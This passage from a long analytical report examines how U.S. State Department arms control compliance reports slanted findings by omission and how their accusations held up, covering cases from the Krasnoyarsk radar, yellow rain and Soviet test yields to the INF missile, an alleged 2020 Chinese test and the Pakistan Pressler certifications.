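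That rule would be reasonable, but State did not apply it consistently. The United States had taken part in the deal for the first four months of the year under review. In the same edition, State also judged Russia and China against their voluntary moratoria on nuclear testing, while acknowledging that the United States did not participate in those commitments. State included both subjects "as a matter of discretion". It used that discretion to publish unfavorable judgments on Russia and China and to withhold one on Iran that would probably have been favorable.

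The August text left out the secrets in the April material but also added to it. Its finding on China relied on a speech that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency gave on May 29, although the spokeswoman said the text included no developments after April 15.

### Too harsh on Iran, or too soft?

Rosen mainly reported that the State Department had been too gentle. American officials told him that an earlier draft described intercepted communications about Iranian attempts to obtain items associated with nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, and that the published text mentioned only "concerns". If they described the draft accurately, the August version was much milder. That version has one general sentence on the subject, which notes Iran's continued interest in dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) that could help it make advanced centrifuges, and it does not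 mention intercepts or submarines.

But State softened only some of the Iran passages between April and August. Even the single August sentence about Iran buying nuclear equipment was an addition, since the April text had nothing on the subject. In August State also added a reference to Iran's "history of denial and deception".

Intercepts are also the kind of material the annexes are meant to protect, since a country that learns of them can change how it communicates. If this was the same draft that the former official said contained classified information, State had to remove that information from the public text, whatever its policy on Iran. Outsiders can't tell whether officials moved the passage to the annex or suppressed it, though a committee with access to both the draft and the annex could.

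The opposite charge, that the April text was slanted against Iran, is easier to test and partly overstated. In the report, State accused Russia of the 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal in England and said that Russia had no legal right to suspend a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, so the chairmen were wrong to write that it made "no substantive mention of Russia". The gap in its coverage of Russia was on nuclear arms and missiles. Iran dominated the nuclear and missile parts, but it was mentioned only once, in passing, in the chemical part and not at all in the biological or conventional parts.

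The State Department also left out an accusation that an official determined to make Iran look as bad as possible could have added in one line. Its *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2019), a separate report on chemical weapons dated the same day, certified that Iran was violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because Iran had never declared chemical weapons it transferred to Libya decades earlier. The department may have thought one report was enough, but the omission fits a hurried and muddled draft better than a careful plot.

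Haste explains why the 2019 text was short, but not what State chose to put in it. The text covered gene editing and amateur biology but omitted what U.S. intelligence agencies believed about Iran. In 2020 State again sent a shortened text to meet the deadline, the *Executive Summary of 2020 CR Findings* (2020), in which it cited reduced staffing during the pandemic but still included findings. Ford quotes its finding that Russia was violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and cites the same summary in noting Russia's compliance with New START. Just Security's critic adds that the law required State to send the report to Congress by April 15, not to post it online that day.

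### Slanting a report without a false sentence

The State Department had a legal argument for dwelling on the archive. Under the American interpretation, an activity's purpose helps determine whether it breaks the treaty's ban on making nuclear weapons. Hiding weapons records and keeping a team of weapons scientists together are both relevant to purpose.

Every sentence about Iran in the April text could have been true. The conditional ones were almost impossible to disprove, since undeclared material "could" be a violation whether or not any existed. But someone who read only that text would have thought the government suspected Iran of preparing to build a bomb, and would not have learned that the intelligence agencies saw no current weapons work. The August version added the agencies' assessment, which contradicted nothing State had written in April but made the same facts about the archive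 look less alarming.

Just Security's critic suggests checking this kind of writing by asking who else the words would fit. Some American allies could also build a weapon fairly quickly, so the phrase "serious concerns" might fit them too. The comparison is imperfect because Iran hid an archive from inspectors and those allies did not. The comparison works better against the April text's warning that Iran could expand enrichment once the deal's limits expired, which the deal allowed.

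Classification affects who can correct a misleading impression. The committees had the fuller text by mid-May, but the public had only the 12 pages for four months. During that time the United States tightened its sanctions on Iranian oil, and Saudi Arabia accused Iran of ordering drone attacks on its oil pumping stations. A member of Congress who knew of secret evidence contradicting that impression could not have quoted it publicly.

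Officials can also slant a report by choosing what to release. The May 29 speech made public an intelligence official's suspicions about Chinese testing. State then cited the speech in its public finding but kept further information in the classified version. Officials may have had good reasons to warn the public, but readers got the accusation without the evidence needed to judge it.

State left a judgment central to the subject out of the April text, then published it in August, which shows that it could do so without harm. If the chairmen described the annex accurately, secrecy can't explain all of the other omissions either. None of this proves what some of the Reuters sources feared, that someone meant to prepare the public for a war.

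The law's main safeguard, the concurrence of the intelligence chief, also does little to prevent slant by omission, because the chief can agree that every sentence is accurate without having a say in what is left out. Congress could require State to publish every annex paragraph marked "(U)", along with the agencies' main conclusion on each country wherever it can be declassified. Committee staff could check the first requirement by comparing the public report with the annex.

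## How the report's findings held up against later evidence

Most findings in the compliance report are never conclusively confirmed or refuted, because the accused country denies them and the evidence stays secret. Nearly all the exceptions concern the Soviet Union or Russia. Soviet and Russian leaders eventually admitted some of what the United States had alleged, and a joint experiment cleared them of another allegation. The range of one disputed missile was proven only when it was used in combat, years after the dispute had led to the end of a treaty.

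### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. The same kind of radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors, which the treaty strictly limited. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, far from any coast and pointing northeast across Soviet land.

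In the 1984 report, the Reagan administration judged that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty, and in 1985 it dropped the qualifier. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted, though the antenna's size and direction were hard to reconcile with that purpose. Members of Congress who toured the unfinished building in 1987 thought it was not yet a violation. Two years later, Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty, confirming the administration's finding.

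The administration was less accurate about the radar's purpose. From 1985 it told Congress that Soviet activities, taken together, suggested preparations for a nationwide missile defense, but no such defense ever appeared. Later Russian accounts suggest that the planners wanted warning of missiles coming from the northeast and chose an inland site because it was much cheaper than one on the Arctic permafrost. Officials could identify the violation with only a photograph, a map and the treaty, but they had to guess why the radar was built.

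### The Soviet biological program

The administration's 1984 finding on biological weapons drew partly on a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials concluded that the germs had come from a weapons facility, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent opponent of biological weapons, thought the Soviet explanation plausible at the time.

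In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive program in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Meselson then took a team to the city, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The American finding was correct but understated the program, which scientists who defected from 1989 onward described as much larger than Western intelligence had supposed.

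The State Department's later wording on Russia is harder to judge. The department softened its language in 2010, and in 2020 it wrote that it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted what it inherited. By April 2025 it was again asserting that Russia has an offensive program, which it described as "absorbed, not dismantled" from Soviet times. Nobody outside the government has been able to check that claim. Yeltsin's admission supports the claim that Russia inherited a Soviet program, but it is not evidence of what Russian laboratories are doing now.

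Officials handled one rumor about chemical weapons well. In the 1993 report, Ford recounts, they noted published claims that Moscow had developed a new nerve agent more effective than VX, and said they lacked the information to judge whether the claims were true. This was the first mention in the series of the agents now known as novichok. In 2018 someone used one against Sergei Skripal in England, and the international chemical weapons inspectorate confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Russia denies responsibility, but the attack made the State Department's old complaint that Russia had not declared everything look much stronger than it had in 2010.

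### Yellow rain

The 1984 finding on biological weapons also accused the Soviets of breaking the convention through the "production, transfer and use of toxins", meaning attacks by Soviet allies in Laos and Cambodia and by Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The administration made this accusation in the same sentence as the one about the Soviet biological weapons program, and with the same confidence. Moscow later admitted the program, but many scientists now doubt the alleged attacks.

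Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people sick and sometimes killed them. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence, a leaf and stem from Cambodia with high levels of fungal poisons called trichothecenes. A few more samples later tested positive, mostly at a single university laboratory.

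Other laboratories could not repeat the result. U.S. Army chemists tested many more samples and did not find the toxins, and neither did British government scientists. Analysts who examined the yellow spots under a microscope found that they were mostly pollen. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were droppings from wild Asian honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms to defecate and scatter droppings over a wide area. The two scientists stood under such a shower in Thailand in 1984. The pollen grains in the spots had also lost their protein, as they would after passing through a bee.

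Bee droppings explain the spots but not why people fell ill. Defenders of the government's case suggested that the attackers had mixed pollen into the weapon, or that refugees had pointed to the wrong substance when describing a real attack. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, who reviewed declassified records in 2007, still thought that the evidence as a whole supported some kind of chemical attack. But an American team that re-interviewed refugees in the mid-1980s found that many accounts were secondhand or changed on retelling, and nobody ever recovered a shell, canister or spray tank containing the poison. The 1984 report's specific claim that the Soviets supplied toxins for use as weapons is probably wrong, but the US government has never withdrawn it.

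### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not enter into force until 1990, but the United States and the Soviet Union had said they would respect the limit until then. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. In an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon describes the treaty as being in "Senate limbo" during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

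American analysts could not stand next to a Soviet test, so they estimated its size from the ground waves that reached distant seismometers. They used a formula of this form:

*m = a + b × log₁₀ Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude, which seismologists measure from the first waves to arrive through the Earth's interior, and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *b* is how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and *a* is how well a particular site turns an explosion into waves that can travel thousands of kilometers. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, an error of only 0.1 in *a* changes the estimated yield by about a third.

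The United States knew the yields of its own explosions and could work out the constants for its Nevada test site. It lacked this information for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in these waves, while the old, cold rock beneath eastern Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb registers as a bigger event in Kazakhstan. The seismologist J. R. Murphy published widely used constants for Nevada in 1981, and Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine used the Kazakh values below in a 1992 study of Soviet tests.

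| Test site | *a* | *b* | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Eastern Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

A Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, the largest the treaty allows, would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 (the logarithm of 150), or 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada constants would calculate (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, which is 2.67. That gives a yield of 10 to the power of 2.67, or about 465 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit. With those constants, any Soviet explosion above about 44 kilotons would have seemed to break the limit.

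By the 1980s American agencies were subtracting a correction for geology when they applied the Nevada formula, and the dispute was over how big the correction should be. The constants in the table imply about 0.4. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 would still have estimated a legal 150-kiloton explosion at roughly 265 kilotons. In 1986, according to press reports, the CIA changed its method, which cut its estimates of large Soviet tests by about a fifth. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a country observing the limit, but that year's compliance report still included the issue.

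The two governments then agreed to measure a test at each other's site. Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists took theirs to Kazakhstan in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield, *Y*, without any assumption about the rock at a distant site. Seismic stations far away recorded the same explosion, which gave its magnitude, *m*. Using these values and a reasonable value for *b*, seismologists could solve the formula for the Kazakh *a*.

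The experiments ended the accusation. Ford, whose history otherwise emphasizes Moscow's cheating, writes that they put the concern to rest by "demonstrating that the Soviets had not been cheating". In its 1990 and 1991 reports, the administration instead charged that underground explosions in the same test program had leaked radioactive material into the air in violation of the 1963 test ban.

The mistake began as an honest scientific problem. It is harder to excuse the administration for keeping the finding for years after its own agencies had begun to revise the numbers. The administration wanted better on-site measurement before it would ratify the treaty, and an unresolved accusation of cheating helped its case.

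### The missile that State reported late

In July 2014 the Obama administration found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The public text did not name the missile or describe the evidence, and Russia denied the charge.

The evidence was hard to interpret because the treaty allowed countries to test sea-launched and air-launched missiles at any range from a fixed stand on land. American officials explained in 2018 that Russia had flown the new missile a long way from a fixed stand and a shorter way from a mobile launcher. Either flight could look legal on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a long-range missile it could fire from a mobile launcher.

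The complaint from Congress was about the years before 2014. Flight tests had begun in 2008, according to Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's top arms control official. But in each edition from 2010 to 2013, the department wrote that no INF issues had been "raised in the intervening period". That may have been literally true, since Washington first raised its concerns with Moscow in May 2013. Republican critics accused the administration of keeping quiet to protect its arms control agenda with Russia, above all the New START treaty, which the Senate approved in December 2010.

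Part of the delay was justified, because analysts needed several flights to rule out an innocent explanation. Officials told reporters in 2014 that they had seen a compliance concern by the end of 2011. If that date is right, State can be excused for omitting the concern from the 2010 and 2011 editions, but not from the next two, where it could have used the existing grade for doubtful cases, in the annex if necessary.

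Allies took longer still, and for several years most of them said little in public, partly because the United States had shared few details. American officials named the missile, the 9M729, in late 2017, and that December the NATO allies said only that a Russian system raised serious concerns. In November 2018 the Dutch government told its parliament that it could confirm the violation from its own sources. On December 4 NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that broke the treaty. The allies accepted this finding more readily than the American response to it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that NATO had preferred to stay in the treaty and press Russia to comply, until the Trump administration chose to leave. The federation, which is generally critical of the compliance report, agrees that Russia was probably in violation.

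In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's container and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometers, just under the limit. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia was firing 9M729 missiles at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but a flight of that length would disprove Russia's stated range.

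### Tests too small to see

Since 2019 State has accused Russia of conducting nuclear tests thousands of times smaller than those disputed in the 1980s, and has voiced similar suspicions about China. State was firm about Russia in the 2019 edition, writing that the United States, including its intelligence agencies, had assessed that Russia had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield". The 2020 edition repeated the finding. Critics seized on the words "if any" in the 2020 edition, quoted earlier, but those words apply only to experiments in 2019, while the accusation covers Russian conduct since 1996.

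Whether the findings hold up also depends on what counts as a test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), points out that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does not define an explosion. He thinks Russia and China may believe it allows very small chain reactions, which the American zero-yield standard prohibits. Daryl Kimball disagrees, maintaining in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty share the American understanding. If Lewis is right, Russia could have done exactly what the State Department describes without thinking it had broken its commitment. No outside evidence has confirmed or refuted the finding on Russia.

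State was far more tentative about China. In 2020 it listed activities at the Lop Nur test site that "raise concern" and said it could not rule out that China had acted inconsistently with its moratorium. It also faulted China for blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. Some news outlets nevertheless reported that Washington had caught China testing. Loftis's *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (2020) pointed out that the summary contained no such conclusion. In August 2026 *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, still overstated what State had published about China, describing the American reports since 2019 as suggesting that both countries were "probably" testing in secret.

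The testing chapter of the April 2025 edition is two short paragraphs. State identified "no new adherence issues" for the unclassified report but remained concerned about Russia and China because of their secrecy and past conduct. A separate chapter cites earlier assessments that Russia had carried out tests without the notice that the 150-kiloton treaty requires. State did not mention an alleged Chinese explosion in June 2020, almost five years earlier. With no 2026 edition publicly available, the accusation came out in speeches.

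### The alleged Chinese test of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests", including one on June 22, 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a CTBT signatory. DiNanno added that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used "decoupling" to hide its activities. In a decoupled test, the bomb explodes in the middle of a large underground cavity, so much less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

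Yeaw supplied the evidence on February 17. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* reports that on February 23 he told the Geneva conference that the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining. China called the allegation groundless and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume U.S. tests.

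The event was tiny. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur in the 1990s, and even the weakest of those shook the ground about 140 times as hard as this event did.

A magnitude alone gives only a rough estimate of an explosion's yield. Under the formula from the 1980s, 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons of explosive with the Kazakh constants and about 36 tons with the Nevada constants. Seismologists derived both sets from much larger explosions, so neither is reliable at this size. The State Department's estimate is 10 tons, according to SWP, and Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the yield might be tens of tons. These figures would be higher if the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity that muffles the signal. SWP assumes that a cavity would reduce the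 signal by a factor of 20 to 40, which turns 10 tons into 200 to 400. Dando thinks that a large enough cavity could hide hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with conventional explosives are smaller. But it reaches that yield only by assuming that China muffled the blast in a cavity, and the main reason to assume this is the suspicion that the blast was nuclear. Without a cavity, the signal would fit a blast the size of a modest industrial explosion.

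The CTBTO, the Vienna organization that runs a worldwide sensor network for the CTBT, was more cautious. On February 6 the CTBTO (2026) said that it could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons and above. It had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at the time in question, according to a passage quoted in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Eleven days later the CTBTO (2026) disclosed that its network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, so it could not determine their cause from these data. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first could easily have thought that the network had recorded nothing.

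The two signals complicate Yeaw's account of a "singular" explosion. SWP suggests that the second came from the cavity collapsing after the blast, which would support the decoupling theory. But the CTBTO's locations for the signals are about 59 kilometers apart, and a collapse would have occurred at the blast site. The CTBTO gave no margins of error, and they could be wide for signals this weak. The distance therefore doesn't rule out a collapse, but it makes that explanation a poor basis for an accusation.

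Dando made the most useful outside analysis of the seismic waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two produce different proportions of compression and shear waves. At Makanchi the proportions were consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station, and Dando thought a natural event was still possible. Lewis had found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data, and CSIS found none in satellite images of the site. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists the remaining possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that its analysts missed, or no test.

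Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously partly because it might. Satellite pictures show new tunnels and housing at Lop Nur. China has also conducted only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so it has more to learn from each additional one. These are good reasons to suspect China, but they would be equally true if nothing had happened on June 22. There is also reason to be suspicious of the accusation's timing, since it came a day after New START expired and a few months after President Trump had called for American testing to resume.

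As of October 2026, Kimball still described the accusations against both countries as lacking independent confirmation. The CTBT allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is now pressing Beijing for mutual visits. These could make the next dispute easier to settle, though visitors could not easily reconstruct a small explosion from 2020. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in which American scientists set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test would look like. Scientists likewise needed an explosion of known size in 1988 to interpret the seismic readings.

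### Which findings to trust

| Accusation | What officials relied on | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite photographs and a clear rule | Right |
| Soviet biological program | An outbreak and secret intelligence | Right, but understated |
| Yellow rain | Refugee accounts and disputed samples | Probably wrong |
| Soviet tests above 150 kilotons | Yields inferred from distant stations | Wrong |
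| INF missile | Flight tests observed over several years | Right, but late |
| Russian low-yield tests | Mostly secret evidence | Untested |
| Chinese test of June 2020 | One weak signal, perhaps with secret evidence | Unconfirmed |

Findings held up well when officials could observe a large object or a long series of tests and compare it with a precise rule. Officials were also right that the Soviet Union was hiding a biological weapons program, although they had little idea of its size. Findings held up badly when they depended entirely on a measurement near the limit of the instruments' resolution, or on sample results that other laboratories could not reproduce. Claims about a country's purpose held up less well than claims about its conduct. Examples include the nationwide missile defense that never appeared and, later, Cuba's alleged biological weapons program.

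The reports erred in both directions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration overstated its case against Moscow on yellow rain and reported a problem with the yields of Soviet nuclear tests when there was none. Around 2010 the Obama administration reported no problem with the INF missile during years when Russia was flight-testing it, and it probably said too little about chemical weapons as well. Ford reads the history of the reports as a record of Moscow's behavior, with more cheating when relations were bad and less when they were good. But the United States was also more willing to accuse Moscow when relations were bad, and it is easy to confuse that willingness with a change in Moscow's behavior.

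The strength of the wording was also a poor guide to which findings would hold up. The "almost certain" violation at Krasnoyarsk was real and the "likely" one on test yields was not, but the finding on toxins, which the report stated without qualification, was weaker than both. The State Department's present definitions would probably have improved the yield finding, because officials who admitted that their evidence was ambiguous would now have to call it a compliance concern.

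Seven cases are too few to give a success rate, and the way they came to light favors the accusers. A guilty government can confirm an accusation by confessing, as Moscow did twice, but an innocent government has no equally convincing way to disprove one. The Soviet Union did so only by letting American scientists bring their instruments to its test site. Wrongful accusations are therefore more likely to remain uncorrected, and breaches that Washington never noticed are missing from the record.

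The public case for a Chinese test in June 2020 rests on a faint seismic signal near the limit of detection, the type of evidence with the worst record. The government may also have better intelligence, such as intercepted messages or a human source at the site, but outside the executive branch, only the committees that receive the classified annexes could know.

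## Pakistan: certifying that a country did not possess a bomb

Every year from 1985 to 1989, an American president certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear bomb. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not make the certification, and most American aid to Pakistan stopped. The government has since declassified some of the memos and intelligence reports from those years, so we can check these certifications against the evidence behind them more closely than we can check most findings in the compliance report.

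### Two claims in one sentence

The Pressler amendment, named after the Republican senator Larry Pressler, took effect on October 1, 1985, as part of the main law on foreign aid. It barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the President certified in writing, during the same fiscal year, that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the proposed aid "will reduce significantly the risk" that it would possess one. The condition is still in the U.S. Code but now covers only military aid and equipment. It originally covered most economic aid too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000).

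The claim about possession is about whether Pakistan has a bomb on the day the President signs, and good enough intelligence could prove it false. The claim about risk is a forecast that Pakistan is much less likely to acquire a bomb with American aid than without it. Even rapid progress at Pakistan's nuclear plants would not refute this forecast, because the program might have moved faster without the aid. A president who could sign the claim about possession therefore had little trouble also signing the forecast.

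The amendment had no waiver, so a president who wanted to keep aiding Pakistan could do so only by signing the certification. If the president did not sign, the aid ended by default, without anyone having to accuse Pakistan of anything.

The presidents gave no reasons in the certificates. Reagan (1986) and Bush (1989), each in a *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, certified both claims in the same single sentence, which repeats the words of the law. The presidents also wrote to Congress each year to explain the forecast. Pressler (1995), in *Pakistan and the F-16's*, showed that all five letters contained an identical passage, which called the aid program part of "the most effective means available" to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb, although what officials knew about Pakistan changed a great deal between the first letter and the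 last.

### Why Congress chose the weaker test

Congress already had a stricter law, the Symington amendment of 1976, which cut off aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that set out to enrich uranium for weapons. The Carter administration applied it to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering an enrichment plant at Kahuta. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the amendment for Pakistan until 1987.

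Some senators wanted a new condition in return. On March 28, 1984, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee adopted a text by two Democrats, Alan Cranston and John Glenn, according to a 2017 column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn by a nuclear historian at the University of Lahore. The text would have required the President to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and was not developing or acquiring one.

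No president could honestly have made the certification that the Cranston-Glenn text required, because an American assessment from 1983, since declassified, had found "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was actively pursuing nuclear weapons. Six days after adopting that text, the committee voted 9–8 to replace it with a version that Pressler and two other Republicans had sponsored. The new version dropped the words about developing and acquiring, and added the forecast about American aid. Congress enacted it in August 1985.

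The historian concludes that the amendment saved the alliance and calls it a "blessing in disguise" for Pakistan. In this account, American officials told Pakistan about the amendment beforehand, described it as the only way to continue the aid, and indicated that the certificates would continue for as long as the aid package lasted. If so, they promised factual findings years before anyone could know the facts. The historian cites no document for the promise, though, and an informal reassurance might have been exaggerated in later accounts.

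Pressler described the same bargain more favorably. He argued that Congress might have ended the aid in 1985 without the amendment, and that the amendment let the United States go on driving the Soviets out of Afghanistan while still requiring, at a minimum, that Pakistan not have the bomb. In both accounts the sponsors wanted the aid to continue, and the accounts differ mainly on whether the limit was serious.

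The administration had both military and nonproliferation arguments for continuing the aid. In September 1985, CIA analysts judged that if the United States cut off aid over the nuclear program, Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, would help the Afghan resistance less and work harder on a bomb. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) summarizes this assessment, which supports the forecast better than anything in the five letters does.

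### What counted as possessing a bomb

American laws and treaties often referred to "manufacturing" or "acquiring" a nuclear device, but according to the historian in Dawn, none had used the word "possess". State Department lawyers therefore had to work out what it meant. Their report was not the department's official position, but it supported the administration's reading of the law.

The question mattered because a bomb has many parts, and a country can finish them at different times. A plant like Kahuta produces enriched uranium as a gas. Technicians have to turn the gas into metal and machine it into a core, which goes inside a shell of high explosive with detonators and a neutron source to start the chain reaction.

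The lawyers concluded that a country possesses a device if it has assembled one or has all the necessary parts, even if it stores them in different places. It does not possess one if it lacks an essential part, even if it could make that part and has decided not to. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, quoted a similar definition to the White House in a 1986 memo, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance*. He wrote that the administration counted as possession either an assembled device or all the elements needed to assemble one "in a short period of time". Pakistan maintained that it did not possess a bomb because it had not assembled one.

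| What Pakistan might have had | State Department lawyers | Definition Adelman quoted | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assembled bomb | Possesses | Possesses | Possesses |
| Every part, stored separately | Possesses | Possesses, if assembly would be quick | Does not possess |
| Enough uranium but no finished core | Does not possess | Unclear | Does not possess |

Under either American definition, a bomb in pieces counted as a bomb, although people often remember the certificates as a trick in which Pakistan kept its bomb in pieces and American presidents pretended not to notice. Pressler made the same point when he argued that, by Pakistan's logic, a country could own hundreds of weapons and still claim to have none by "not tightening down the last screw" on each. Presidents could keep signing because a bomb with a missing part did not count. Even if Pakistan had a tested design, explosives,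 detonators and a store of bomb-grade uranium, the President could certify that it had no bomb as long as nobody had made the core.

The White House did not hide this reading from Congress. The passage that appears in all five letters treats developing a device and possessing one as separate stages, describing the aid as reducing the risk that Pakistan "will develop and ultimately possess" one. In a letter accompanying one of the later certificates, the president stated more directly that the legal test was whether Pakistan possessed a device, not whether it was trying to develop one or had already developed the relevant capacities. This reading was fair, since the committee had deleted the word "developing" from the text.

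The reading is weak because it ignores time. A country that needs a year to make the missing part gets the same certificate as one that needs a week. The State Department's lawyers saw this problem and warned of "grey areas" that depended on when a country had decided to stop. The definition Adelman quoted does account for time, but nobody seems to have said how short a "short period" was.

### 1985 and 1986: Pakistan crosses a red line

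Reagan had given Zia a stricter standard in private. At a meeting in December 1982, he told Zia that the United States would have to end military aid if Pakistan assembled or tested a device, passed the technology to others, violated international safeguards, or extracted plutonium from spent fuel outside safeguards. In September 1984 he added enriching uranium above 5 percent to the list. Power reactors use uranium enriched to roughly that level, while bombs usually need about 90 percent.

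Officials called these limits "red lines", but this one was weak from the start. Adelman had wanted the letter to threaten an aid cutoff explicitly. Reagan instead wrote that enrichment above 5 percent would have "the same significance" as the other activities and the same implications for military aid. Zia had promised the American ambassador to stay below 5 percent, but according to Burr, he did not mention the figure in his written reply in November, in which he denied any intention of making a bomb.

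Reagan signed the first certificate on November 25, 1985, and it was probably accurate. Eurasia Review's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a reprint of a Congressional Research Service report, quotes an intelligence estimate from that year that Pakistan had "a workable design" but was a year or two away from having enough highly enriched uranium for a device. The one contrary report came on December 7, when the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. The agency had heard similar claims before and was trying to confirm them, but nothing released since suggests that it did.

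By June 1986 the estimate was out of date. Adelman told the White House that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium "for one or more nuclear devices". Pakistan had broken the 5 percent pledge, and when American officials confronted Zia with the evidence, "he lied to us again". Adelman did not see how his agency could make "a convincing statutory certification" that autumn. He thought the uranium cast doubt on the claim that Pakistan did not possess a bomb, and that the country's continuing work undermined the forecast.

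Even so, Adelman, the most forceful critic inside the government, did not ask the President to refuse to sign. He wanted to use the law as a threat and was not eager to see it carried out. He recommended suspending military sales until the end of September while officials reviewed the policy, and expected Zia to stop enriching if he had to choose between bomb-grade uranium and aid. If Zia refused, Adelman assumed that Washington would not want to end the aid, and thought it might have to accept the enrichment "while toughing it out with Congress".

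The State Department took a milder position. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes the department's briefing book for the Pakistani prime minister's visit in July. In it, the department estimated that Kahuta, at full capacity, could produce enough material for several devices a year. It called the next certificate "very problematic" unless Pakistan showed some restraint, but still assessed that Pakistan did not possess a device.

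Reagan signed the certificate on October 27. About a week later, the Washington Post story *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5 percent and, in one source's words, was "two screwdriver turns" from a bomb. An official quoted in the story said the administration still had "serious concerns" and that nobody should take the certificate as approval of Pakistan's program.

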